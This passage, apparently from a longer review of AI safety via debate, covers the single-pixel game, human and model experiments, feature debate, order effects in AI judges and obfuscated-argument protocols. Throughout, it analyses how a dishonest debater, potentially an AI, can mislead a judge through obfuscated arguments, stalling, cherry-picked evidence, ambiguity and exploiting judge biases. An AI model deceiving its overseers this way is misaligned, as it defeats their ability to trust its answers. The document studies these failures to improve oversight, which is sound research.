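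The debaters talk to the judge, in the same room or over a text channel, and can draw rectangles on the picture. The judge sees these rectangles on a blank background. Both the debaters' statements and their rectangles can be false. The judge's only reliable evidence is the one pixel each debater may reveal during the game, which the website always shows in its real colour. The code is still public as OpenAI's *Single pixel debate game*, though OpenAI no longer updates it. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar game with a Wikipedia page that the judge can't see, where the debaters can reveal only one word.

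### Why one pixel can be enough

Under the one-pixel rule, debaters can still describe other pixels in words. If Alice falsely says that a certain pixel is green, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can assume that he accepts the claim. Alice can describe a hundred pixels this way, and Bob needs only one reveal to expose a false description. Irving and colleagues therefore don't consider the rule a serious restriction. They think the limits that matter are the length of the debate and whether the judge understands it.

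Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, can't admit this, presumably because green eyes are much more common in cats. He can't deny that it's green either, since Alice could reveal the pixel. So he lies and calls it a blade of grass, and Alice replies that there should then be more green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.

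Bob now has to say what colour those pixels are. If he says green, Alice reveals one of them and wins. If he says they aren't green, he has to explain why the blade of grass stops there, and his explanation will probably commit him to more claims about pixels. The debate goes on until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left.

Sometimes a debate ends without either player having to reveal any of the picture. In a sample debate from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the picture shows a puppy with bricks in the background. The honest player marks a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest player objects that part of the head would then be next to it, where there is only brick. The liar says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest player answers that there would then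 be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but that area is all one colour, and the liar resigns.

### What the players at OpenAI found

When Irving and colleagues played the game informally, the honest player usually won. They found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge if the players knew how to play. They don't report how many games they played or how many the honest player won, and they left formal experiments to future work. In March 2019, Irving told the Future of Life Institute that his team had run only "a very small, informal number" of debates with people in all three roles.

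A judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because the honest player can read them off while the liar has to make them up. The honest players won even though the judge usually had to ask for information slowly. This makes the result look more impressive, but it also suggests that much of their advantage came from how slowly people lie. By 2019, Irving and Askell were wary of the result and wrote that it was hard to know whether it was real or an artifact that would disappear with AI debaters.

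An early player who goes by Vaniver wrote about several games in May 2018 and described the same advantage. When everyone could talk quickly, the honest player immediately pointed out the eyes, nose, mouth, ears and paws. The liar had to consider whether each lie would be easy to expose and whether each true statement would reveal the animal.

A liar could prepare by imagining a complete fake photograph to describe, but the players didn't have enough time to do this. Vaniver suggested giving the liar software that alters the photograph or finds the most similar real photograph of the other animal. Bob could then describe an actual picture of a dog as quickly and consistently as Alice describes the cat. An AI debater could presumably do something similar without help. Against such a liar, the honest player would have to rely on the pixel, which might still be enough, since two photographs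 will usually differ a lot in many places. Games played this way would test the one-pixel rule better than games in which the liar improvises.

Another way to remove such giveaways is to show finished transcripts to new judges, who can't hear anyone hesitate. Irving and Askell tried this with informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In the first debate, a lay judge who was present but said little misunderstood the question and picked the liar. Irving, the honest debater, didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding. For the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout and still showed the transcript to other judges afterwards.

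### Coats, whiskers and shades of grey

Vaniver was more optimistic about debate after the games. But according to Shah's (2018) summary in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, Vaniver still worried that the method succeeds on toy examples because they are toy examples.

Pupils suit the rules very well because a cat's can be a vertical slit, while a dog's is round. If one player draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and the other draws a square one, some pixels will be in only one of the boxes. The players have to disagree about those pixels, so revealing one can settle the dispute. The judge can also ask both players to mark the eyes and nose, because cats and dogs have very different faces. Vaniver thought a liar had essentially lost once the honest player had identified the eyes and nose, unless the liar could plausibly put them somewhere else. With one black cat, a liar could have claimed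 that a spot on its chest was the nose and that the animal was a chocolate labrador.

The value of other features as evidence depends on what the judge knows. In one game, Vaniver was arguing honestly for a tortoiseshell cat. Dogs can be brindle but not tortoiseshell, so Vaniver pointed out the patches of colour and explained what they meant. This is strong evidence to a judge who knows about coats. Any other judge has to trust the debater. A liar could invent a rule about which animals have which coats and state it just as confidently, and the judge couldn't refute it by looking at the picture.

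In another game Vaniver was the judge, and both players agreed on a colouring that only dogs have. The player arguing for a cat presumably didn't know this, or they would have disputed the colours. The answer was obvious only because the judge knew something that at least one debater didn't, whereas debate is supposed to work when the judge knows less than the debaters.

Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but a single pixel can't show them. A light pixel might belong to a whisker, to white fur, or to dark fur reflecting the light. Alice could read out the colours of a diagonal row of pixels, but Bob could accept every one of them and say that the row is a piece of straw.

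Small lies about colour cause a different problem. Say Bob calls a light grey pixel medium grey. If Alice reveals it, the judge sees a grey pixel with nothing to compare it to and may not know who is right. Alice has also used up her only reveal, so Bob can now say that a white pixel is black. So she may do better to let the small lie pass. But then the judge can no longer assume that unchallenged claims are true, and the argument that one pixel is enough relies on that assumption.

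In one of Vaniver's games, a player revealed a pixel and claimed it was part of a pupil. Its brightness was about 64 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a bit light for a pupil. The opponent then revealed the pixel next to it, which was almost black at about 8 and belonged to the real pupil. The first player had told the truth about the pixel's colour but lied about what it was part of.

### Agreeing on the pixels and disputing what they mean

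A pixel can settle a dispute only if the players disagree about its colour but agree about what the colour would show. A liar can prevent this by describing every pixel truthfully and lying only about what the pixels mean. For example, Alice might say that if a certain pixel is dark, it must be the animal's nose. If Bob agrees but says the pixel is light, revealing it settles the dispute. But if he says it's dark because it's chest fur, revealing it doesn't help.

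The most serious problem Vaniver found is that debaters can agree about the facts and still disagree about what they imply, as often happens with questions outside the game. In Vaniver's example, one debater argues that a drug extends life by clearing out aged cells, and the other argues that it shortens life because so many cells die at once. The two could agree about every measurement, and the judge might still need to know as much about the subject as they do, or more, to decide between them.

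A commenter replied that the debaters should state the exact amounts of red, green and blue in a pixel, and that the judge should rule against anyone who relied on subjective impressions. This would settle disputes about greys, because if Bob says that a pixel's brightness is 128 and it is really 180, Alice can prove him wrong with that one pixel. If the judge punished every false number, even a liar who described a doctored copy of the photograph, with every pixel only slightly different, would get caught. The commenter added that Alice could list many values. This might not prove that Bob is lying, but it should make her more likely to win, which may be enough for training to favour honesty.

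Vaniver answered that players talk about impressions because it saves time. "The eye is here" is much shorter than a list of colour values. If talking took no time, each player could describe the entire picture pixel by pixel and then choose one pixel of the other's version to check. Only the honest player would find a false one. But in the intended uses of debate, the judge's time is scarce, and a non-expert may not learn much from raw data.

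The liar can also get around the check more simply, by describing the real picture and arguing that it shows a dog. This fails with an ordinary photograph of a cat, because the judge could colour in the pixels and see the cat. But most judges can't tell from a table of blood tests whether a drug is safe. Measured values make it harder to lie about the data, but a debater could still lie about what the data mean.

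The other reply was that an honest debater can sometimes educate the judge, for instance by pointing to a section of a textbook. This would work for the tortoiseshell cat. A judge who can look up which animals have that coat no longer has to trust Vaniver, and an invented rule about coats becomes as risky as a false claim about a pixel. The commenter accepted that education won't always be possible and didn't know what to do then. Education seems least likely to work on new questions, which no textbook covers, and on questions where a person needs years of practice to apply what the textbook says. These include some of the questions on which people would most like help from AI systems.

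Vaniver also worried that a liar could make five arguments for a dog when the honest player can perhaps disprove only one. Under the 2018 rules, one disproof should be enough. That rule is easy to apply if the liar gets a colour wrong. But if all five arguments are interpretations, Alice can only reply with another interpretation, and the judge may well be more impressed by the five.

### When neither player is lying

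People at Vaniver's office once played the game with a drawing instead of a photograph. One player thought it showed a cat, and the other thought it showed a dog. Both believed they had to play the liar, so each argued for the animal they didn't see. The drawing had huge, round pupils like a dog's and a pink, triangular nose like a cat's. The ears were pointed like a cat's, and the fur looked more like a dog's, although it may have been wet. The players could agree on the colour of every pixel and still disagree about how much each feature counted.

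The central claim doesn't help here, because it concerns how hard it is to lie, and neither player's real opinion was a lie. A commenter suggested that uncertain debaters should give probabilities and defend them, but complained that the 2018 paper doesn't give a good idea of what such a debate would look like. Vaniver hoped that a debate would at least lead the judge quickly to the main point of disagreement, or show that the available information can't settle it. The full proposal lets a debater win by admitting ignorance, which may well be the best answer for this drawing, but the cat-or-dog game requires both players to pick an animal.

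In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested sincere disagreements on a larger scale, with AI models in all three roles. The debaters were four vision-language models, which can process both pictures and text, and the judge was a model that can process only text. The debaters answered questions about pictures, including mathematical diagrams and college-level material. When two models gave different answers, each described the picture and defended its own answer for two rounds.

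The table shows how often the answers were right on questions where each model disagreed with another. In this version of consultancy, the judge could ask the model questions.

| Model | Its own answer | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

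In the strongest model's debates, judges who had never seen the pictures did 5.5 points better than if they had always believed that model. But having an opponent added almost nothing to the judges' score when the strongest model was arguing, compared with nearly 13 points when the weakest was. When one model was much better than the other, debate could make the answers worse. About four verdicts in ten were wrong, although some of these were on multiple-choice questions where neither debater may have had the right answer.

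This judge had no pixel to check and could only compare each model's arguments with common sense and with that model's own description of the picture. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model that describes things that aren't there can mislead such a judge. They may add to this risk by instructing the judge to give more credit to detailed claims. At OpenAI, asking for details worked against human liars, but a model that has misread a picture can describe its mistake in any amount of detail.

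## Questions where the false side has the easier case

In the cat-or-dog game, a few sentences about ears or pupils can expose a lie. Many true answers take much longer to defend, so an honest debater who has a good reply to everything can still lose because the replies don't fit within the debate's length limit.

Kovařík and Carey show how this happens in a simple model called feature debate. The world is a list of features, like the pixels of a picture. Each debater gets N turns and reveals one feature per turn. The judge starts with a probability for each way the world might be, updates on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins, by a margin that depends on how much closer it is.

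Debaters in this model never lie about a feature, because the judge can check one feature per debate and punish a false claim. They can only choose what to show, as in the digit game.

If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on at most N, debate reaches the true answer. Either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the judge then knows the answer whatever the other debater does. But if the answer depends on N + 1 features, debate can fail completely. In the worst case, a debater's best answer is 0 when the true answer is 1.

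### Four bolts and two turns each

Suppose a bridge is safe only if four bolts are all sound. All four are sound, but the judge starts by giving each an independent 50% chance of being sound. Alice argues that the bridge is safe, Bob argues that it isn't, and each has two turns. Alice uses hers to show that two of the bolts are sound. Bob uses his to show the judge the colour of the paint, which is irrelevant. Because two bolts remain unchecked, the judge gives the bridge only a 25% chance of being safe, and Bob wins.

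| Bolts that Alice has shown to be sound | Judge's estimate that the bridge is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 |

The debate ends at 1/4, which is closer to Bob's 0 than to Alice's 1, so Bob wins. If one bolt had been cracked, Bob could have refuted "safe" in one turn, but Alice needs four turns to refute a false "unsafe".

With three turns each, the judge's estimate would end at 1/2 and the debaters would tie. To get complete failure with only one turn missing, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and count a condition as met only if the value is exactly 1. The judge gives an unseen feature zero probability of being exactly 1, so the estimate stays at 0 until Alice has shown every feature.

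The example is a little unfair to debate because its judge is naive. Bob had two chances to show a cracked bolt and talked about paint instead. A judge who wondered why would conclude that he had no cracked bolt to show. The judge in the model updates as if nobody had chosen the evidence, much like the fixed judge in the digit experiment.

### Odd or even

Now suppose the question is whether the number of cracked bolts is odd. If each bolt has a 1/2 chance of being cracked, the judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until every bolt is visible. Either debater can keep it there by withholding one bolt, so the best answer to give is 1/2, which is wrong whether the number is odd or even. In an online discussion of the model, a commenter objected that the debate did no harm, because the judge also started at 1/2. That seems right, as long as people read 1/2 as "we don't know".

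A slightly different judge does much worse. Suppose the judge thinks each bolt has only a 1% chance of being cracked, but in fact all four are. As the debaters reveal the bolts one by one, the judge's probability that the number of cracked bolts is odd goes from 4% to 97%, 2%, 99%, and then 0%, so the judge is very confident at every stage. As long as a bolt is still hidden, whoever speaks last can reverse the verdict by revealing it or keep the verdict by talking about the paint.

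If the judge's expectations were correct, the chance of finding four cracked bolts would be one in a hundred million, so a well-informed judge would hardly ever have this problem. But Kovařík and Carey point out that such behaviour might be normal with a biased judge. If bolts often crack and the judge believes they almost never do, the verdict will swing like this in ordinary debates.

### Cheap doubts

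A debater can also win by stalling. Suppose Bob truthfully reveals that the maker recalled the batch of steel used for the bolts. This would normally defeat Alice's case, but someone retested these bolts and they passed. Alice now has to use a turn to explain the retest. In a worse version, she has to produce three test certificates to answer Bob's one remark.

Suppose Alice argues, correctly, that a bridge is safe, and Bob argues that it isn't. If Alice's own case takes K turns, and Bob raises d doubts that each take k turns to answer, she needs K + dk turns. With one turn for each of four bolts, and three doubts that take three turns each to answer, Alice needs 13 turns, while Bob needs three. If the judge runs out of patience before Alice finishes, the bridge looks unsafe.

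*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* raises a similar worry about public arguments. A short case for a minimum wage can be attractive, and its author, who thinks the case fails, says that explaining why might take a slim textbook. The opponent then has a whole textbook to pick holes in. (Economists disagree about minimum wages, so another example might have been safer.)

A commenter replied that this is how debate should work, because long arguments are less likely to be sound. An argument with 20 steps, each 95% likely to be right, has only about a 36% chance of being right throughout. A judge therefore has good reason to distrust a long argument from a stranger. But Alice may have checked all 20 steps, and debate is supposed to let the judge benefit from her checking.

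### Letting the debaters question each other

The commenter in the discussion of feature debate objected more broadly that the 2018 game allows much more than revealing features. Debaters can make general claims and challenge each other about them. If Bob says the bridge is unsafe, Alice can ask him which bolt is cracked. He has to name one, she shows it is sound, and he loses. This works just as well with a million bolts. Kovařík and Carey agree that such high-level claims seem critical for the success of debate.

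Questions can also fix the odd-or-even problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses a technique called cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For the bolts, she would write down after each one whether the count so far is odd or even. If her final answer is wrong, at least one entry doesn't follow from the one before. The judge checks only the entry Bob points to, the previous entry and that bolt. With a million bolts, the judge reads only about 20 bits, most of which identify the entry Bob chose.

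The judge has little to check, but Alice still has to write a million entries and Bob has to find the wrong one. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper lists as open problems whether the result holds for weaker debaters and whether debates between language models behave this way.

Stalling becomes harder too if Bob has to stake his case on one doubt. Alice then answers that doubt and ignores the others.

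Kovařík accepted in the discussion that questions would eliminate these examples. He still expected every format to limit how much a debater can explain to a given judge, and he expected debaters to be unable to defend claims that need more explanation than that. This seems plausible, because a dispute about a million bolts is easy to reduce to a dispute about one bolt, but it's much less clear how to reduce a dispute about whether a program is well designed. Sometimes, too, neither debater can find the faulty step in a long argument.

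Researchers may also have reasons not to narrow debates like this. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a format in which the judge evaluates the whole argument instead of a single point of disagreement. This should make debates less brittle, but it makes some questions extremely laborious to resolve and perhaps makes others impossible.

### Answers with short defences

In Wei Dai's example of the same problem, AI systems write small, fast programs because good design takes too long to explain. Wei Dai also saw that this problem conflicts with a safety measure, since Irving and colleagues want statements to be short so that no single statement can manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. But their theorem lets statements grow with the length of the question and answer. If statements have to stay short, the number of rounds must grow instead, and for a novel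 or a large program that number might become impractical.

Irving thought the important question was whether this bias towards short defences leads to misleading answers or only to less precise ones, such as "I don't know". Feature debate can produce either kind. The odd-or-even question can end in a harmless answer of 1/2, but Bob's answer of "unsafe" beats a true answer.

The bias would also affect people who use only the opening answer, because a system that kept losing debates over its well-designed programs would stop writing them.

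Short debates lead to smaller errors when people know that later arguments matter less. Kovařík and Carey analyse a version in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. The error is then at most a sixteenth of the answer's possible range if each debater gets 16 turns, and at most about a thousandth if each gets 100. However, few questions have arguments ranked this way.

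### A case made of many weak points

A true answer may rest on a lot of weak evidence. Suppose 20 independent pieces of evidence favour the truth, each 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the answer is true as if it is false. Three other pieces favour a falsehood, each by a factor of four. A judge who starts at even odds and hears all 23 pieces ends up about 98% sure of the truth. But if each debater has three turns and can present only three pieces, the judge ends up only about 5% sure of the truth.

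Alice could try to compensate by putting all 20 pieces into one statement and giving her confidence in each. But Wei Dai objected that Bob can then attack the piece she overstated most.

More evidence can make Alice's case more reliable and also easier to attack. Suppose her stated confidence in each point is off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If she makes ten points, she will have overstated the worst of them by about 8 percentage points on average. If she makes forty, that rises to about 11, even though the standard deviation of her average error falls from about 1.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

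A judge could overlook small overstatements, but Holland and colleagues showed that a debater can exploit that tolerance. Christiano suggested training a model to predict how a debate about each point would end, so that the judge could consider all the points instead of only the one Bob picked. This should help a lot with cherry-picking, though the predictions can't be more trustworthy than the debates they come from.

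Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. Alice might say that her 20 pieces of evidence together favour her answer by about 3,300 to 1. If Bob disagrees, they repeatedly halve the disputed evidence until one piece is left, as in the debate about primes.

This works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition or multiplication, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works in general. If ten of Alice's pieces all come from the same unreliable witness, each could look fine on its own while the total is far too high. Bob then has to explain why she shouldn't have multiplied them, and the judge needs to know enough probability to follow him.

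### Admitting that nobody can tell

The rule that rewards justified admissions of ignorance, which helped with the hidden coin, also covers questions that are too hard for the debate to settle. Irving and colleagues suggest that in the vacation example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat this, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets.

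The rule works well for the bridge. Alice says that two turns each aren't enough to tell whether it is safe. If a bolt is cracked, Bob can show it and win. If all four bolts are sound, he has nothing to show, so Alice wins. A false answer of "unsafe" no longer succeeds, but the user gets "we can't tell" when the truth is "safe".

Stalling is a harder case. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements about who will win a long game. Alice says the game will go on too long to tell, and the two then play it. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he proves that the debate could settle the question. If Alice can delay her loss beyond that, she proves her claim, but it is true partly because she stalled. Rewarding claims of ignorance therefore gives a debater with a losing case a respectable reason to stall.

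Judges also have to avoid rewarding admissions of ignorance so much that debaters never answer anything. Developers would notice this problem, but Irving and colleagues warn that developers may miss the opposite one, in which a debater answers confidently when it should admit ignorance and its opponent can't win by pointing this out.

### Speaking order and verdicts that settle

Judges could also make speaking order fair by giving one side a handicap, as Go gives the second player 6.5 extra points. Kovařík and Carey see a large last-speaker advantage mainly as a warning sign, since one can always randomise the order.

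Experiments have found large order effects, though they don't always favour the last speaker. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last. The weaker AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested favoured whichever argument came first. In that study, the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, and the researchers showed each debate in both orders. The table gives the judges' accuracy in one of the setups.

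| Judge | Before the debate | Correct side first | Correct side second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |

Gemma must have changed its verdict with the order in at least 65% of the debates. Running both orders treats the debaters equally, but all three judges were still less accurate than before the debate, averaging about 74%, 70% and 62% correct across the two orders.

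People may favour the first speaker too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and name the culprit. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, even though the second speaker had the last word. However, the study used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from the stories. Showing each story in both orders would have made the result much more convincing.

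A debate can also pass the order test and still reach a badly wrong result. The judge of the bridge ends at 1/4 whoever speaks first, and the judge who hears only three of Alice's 20 weak points ends at 5% either way. Kovařík and Carey prove that order never matters in their model when the evidence is independent and both sides play well. The test catches the judge who swings between odd and even, and it should catch some stalling, since the other side can't answer a doubt raised on the last turn.

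The other check is whether the judge's opinion settles as the debate goes on. Accuracy alone can't show this, because it also stays flat when as many verdicts change for the worse as for the better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, additional rounds improved accuracy in consultancy but not in debate, which might or might not mean that the debate verdicts had settled.

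Even a verdict that settles can be wrong. In the example with 20 weak points, the judge's confidence in the truth goes from 50% to 27%, then 12%, then 5% as each side presents its evidence, which looks just like a debate converging on the right answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest a better check for this kind of debate. If both sides present their strongest evidence first, nothing Alice has left can be stronger than her last piece, which limits how far the verdict could still move. Seventeen more pieces of that strength would bring the judge back to 98%. A judge who knew she had that many left would know not to trust the 5%, but in most debates nobody tells the judge how many arguments are left.

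## Lies that neither debater can expose

Even a refutation short enough for any debate is useless if the honest debater doesn't know it. As safeguards, the 2018 proposal suggested running both debaters on the same network and letting each see the other's internal computations, so that either would notice if the other lied on purpose.

Irving and colleagues added that training should treat these computations as fixed, so Alice doesn't learn to think in ways that confuse Bob. Later researchers haven't always let the debaters see each other's computations. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model plays both sides, but each side reasons privately and the opponent sees only the finished text.

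Even with full access to Alice's network, Bob can't expose every lie. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a thousand-step argument and doesn't know which step is wrong. Bob can tell from her network that she doesn't believe the conclusion, but he can't learn from it where the mistake is. Since he is only as capable as she is, he can't find the mistake on his own either.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

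In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had people play the debaters and the judge. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) Only the debaters understood the physics. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

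At first the debaters wrote free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and workers from the website Mechanical Turk were supposed to judge the transcripts, but they tended to rush. The researchers then found smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The dishonest debater would ignore questions, pretend not to understand them, or change the subject.

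The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters made an argument of two to four claims and objected to parts of the other's argument. A debater could accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate based only on the last round. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

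Dishonest debaters then used ambiguous language. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, its displacement increases and so the water spills over. The first part is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice that is left, but then the second part doesn't follow. The researchers responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning. Because human debaters can't be copied, the researchers proposed using a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

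They also screened later judges, accepting only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

None of this stopped one trick that Barnes found while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water further than the other. Barnes was sure that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe has higher pressure and so should squirt further. The honest side was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't say where. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if nobody could show a flaw in it.

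The researchers didn't want to rely on the judge finding the perpetual motion machine more convincing, because the judge would then have to weigh two large arguments against each other instead of checking one small claim. That seems unlikely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

*Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano published in December 2020, calls an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither knows which few steps make it invalid. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

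The liar picks a related claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The liar then asserts this claim, argues that it implies the answer, and defends both the claim and the implication in the same way. After enough repetitions, the liar either is defending something true or has collected many false assumptions, which make it easy to argue for almost anything.

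### One mistake in 1,024 steps

*Debate update* also gives a clearer version in formal logic. Alice wants to prove a false statement, F. She picks an unrelated statement, A, that has an even chance of being true as far as either debater can tell. Then she claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of her claims is false.

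| | "A" | "If A, then F" |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | true | false |
| A is false | false | true |

Bob knows that one of the two claims is false, but he can only guess which. Alice can split both claims again with new statements of the same kind. That gives four claims, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false.

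Each claim is now about 99.9% likely to be true. If Bob is honest about his uncertainty, he has to agree with Alice about almost everything except the conclusion. If he picks a branch at random in each round, the last claim is false in only one debate in 1,024.

Checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps the judge decide whether it is sound. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, and the judge thinks it is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one mistake. If the judge checks ten steps at random and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.2%. To be 90% sure, the judge has to check 911 steps and find them all correct.

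Random checks would be much more effective if a false conclusion needed many mistakes. If at least 1% of the steps had to be wrong, checking 300 steps at random would find a mistake about 95% of the time, however long the argument was.

In the debate about primes, guessing remains a poor strategy for Bob even if the debaters can count exactly in ranges of about a million numbers and estimate beyond that. Suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below 2⁴⁰ by eight and spreads the error over the whole range as well as she can. Bob has to make twenty guesses before he reaches a range small enough to count. His chance of ending up in one with a mistake is at most about one in 131,000.

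### The same complaint against a sound argument

The judge can't believe Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because Alice could say the same about any long argument of his. A judge who trusts arguments until someone shows a mistake will accept Alice's lie, but a judge who distrusts them until someone has checked every step will reject Bob's true answers.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody is known to have found. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Bob runs a test that shows it does, and adds a proof that the test is reliable. Alice picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob can't say which claim is false, because if he could do this reliably for any X, he could find the factors. Alice replies that Bob's proof also contains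 a mistake, and that she doesn't know where it is either.

They don't think this example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than finding the factors, so if nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't check all of Bob's steps, which seems a fair question.

The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, which already contained about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. At the lowest level, the debaters' probabilities for a claim differed by at most about four percentage points. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater, which is probably unrealistic.

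An honest expert may know the answer from experience and have to construct a completely different argument for a layperson, so a mismatch between a debater's argument and the reasoning that really led to its answer may not reveal a lie. Another commenter suggested that Bob start a debate about whether Alice's argument is of the obfuscated kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that Bob's reasons might come down to having solved many physics problems and feeling that Alice's approach makes things messy. In an interview with Filan, Barnes said that debate is at best an extremely inefficient way to draw out such knowledge. To check a rule of thumb that worked on all of a model's training data, one might have to go through the data again.

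### When lying is cheaper than refuting

This problem bears directly on the central claim that honesty wins. As before, L is the effort a lie takes, R is the effort of refuting it, and B is the most effort either debater can make. In the logic example, Alice only has to split the claims that Bob picks. Ten splits are enough for an argument of 1,024 steps, and twenty for one of about a million. Each extra split requires one more statement from Alice and doubles the number of steps Bob has to search.

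Suppose a split and a check each take one unit of effort, and each debater has 10,000 units. Alice's twenty-split lie then takes her 20 units, and Bob may need about a million to refute it, so L is far below B and R is far above it. Lying is still much easier than refuting the lie, even though the debaters are equally able and there is a one-sentence refutation that the judge would recognise.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. The argument must therefore be small compared with the debaters' computing power, or so robust that only many mistakes could overturn it. If it is small enough to check completely, the debaters could write it all out, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read it without any debate. The researchers believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

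The evidence from people is weaker than the logical argument. Barnes said nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. A better physicist might have seen the mistakes at once. But Barnes also suspected that people aren't naturally very good at this strategy, and that AI systems might be better at it.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

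The doubly-efficient protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2023 avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument, so that an honest debater can win with modest computation. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues later explained, an AI that has written some code, for example, would then have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the debaters go into detail only where they disagree.

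The prover-estimator protocol of 2025 keeps that advantage by changing who has to find the mistake. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can now give each claim a 10% chance of being false instead of having to pick one. To earn a large reward, Alice has to find a claim for which his probability is badly wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She will usually pick a true claim, where he is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten more in the same way, he will be off by at most one point in the next round. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument that she doesn't understand.

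The drawback is that Bob can also defeat a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its claims, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one that small errors in the claims seldom overturn. A mathematical proof is not stable in this sense, because one wrong step is fatal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate only the fuzzier claims. When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects Alice's answer even if it is true, which is at least safer than accepting a false one.

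The theorem also allows Bob a lot of computation. His allowance grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes at a time. For ten claims, this factor alone is about a billion. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. Nobody could run that procedure, and the proof doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such a Bob.

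Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute list "no obfuscated arguments" among the three key assumptions of their 2025 safety case. They were optimistic that the prover-estimator protocol would meet this assumption, but they weren't sure how to show that the relevant arguments are stable, and left that evidence blank. They note that safety may not depend on stability, since the protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable, although a system that seldom answers wouldn't be much use.

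In the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, Bob picks a claim at random, weighted by how much the conclusion depends on it. He needs to understand that dependence, but he doesn't need to know which claims are false or even estimate their probabilities. The protocol clearly improves on the 2018 game for robust arguments, but for Alice's 1,024 steps it does no better than guessing.

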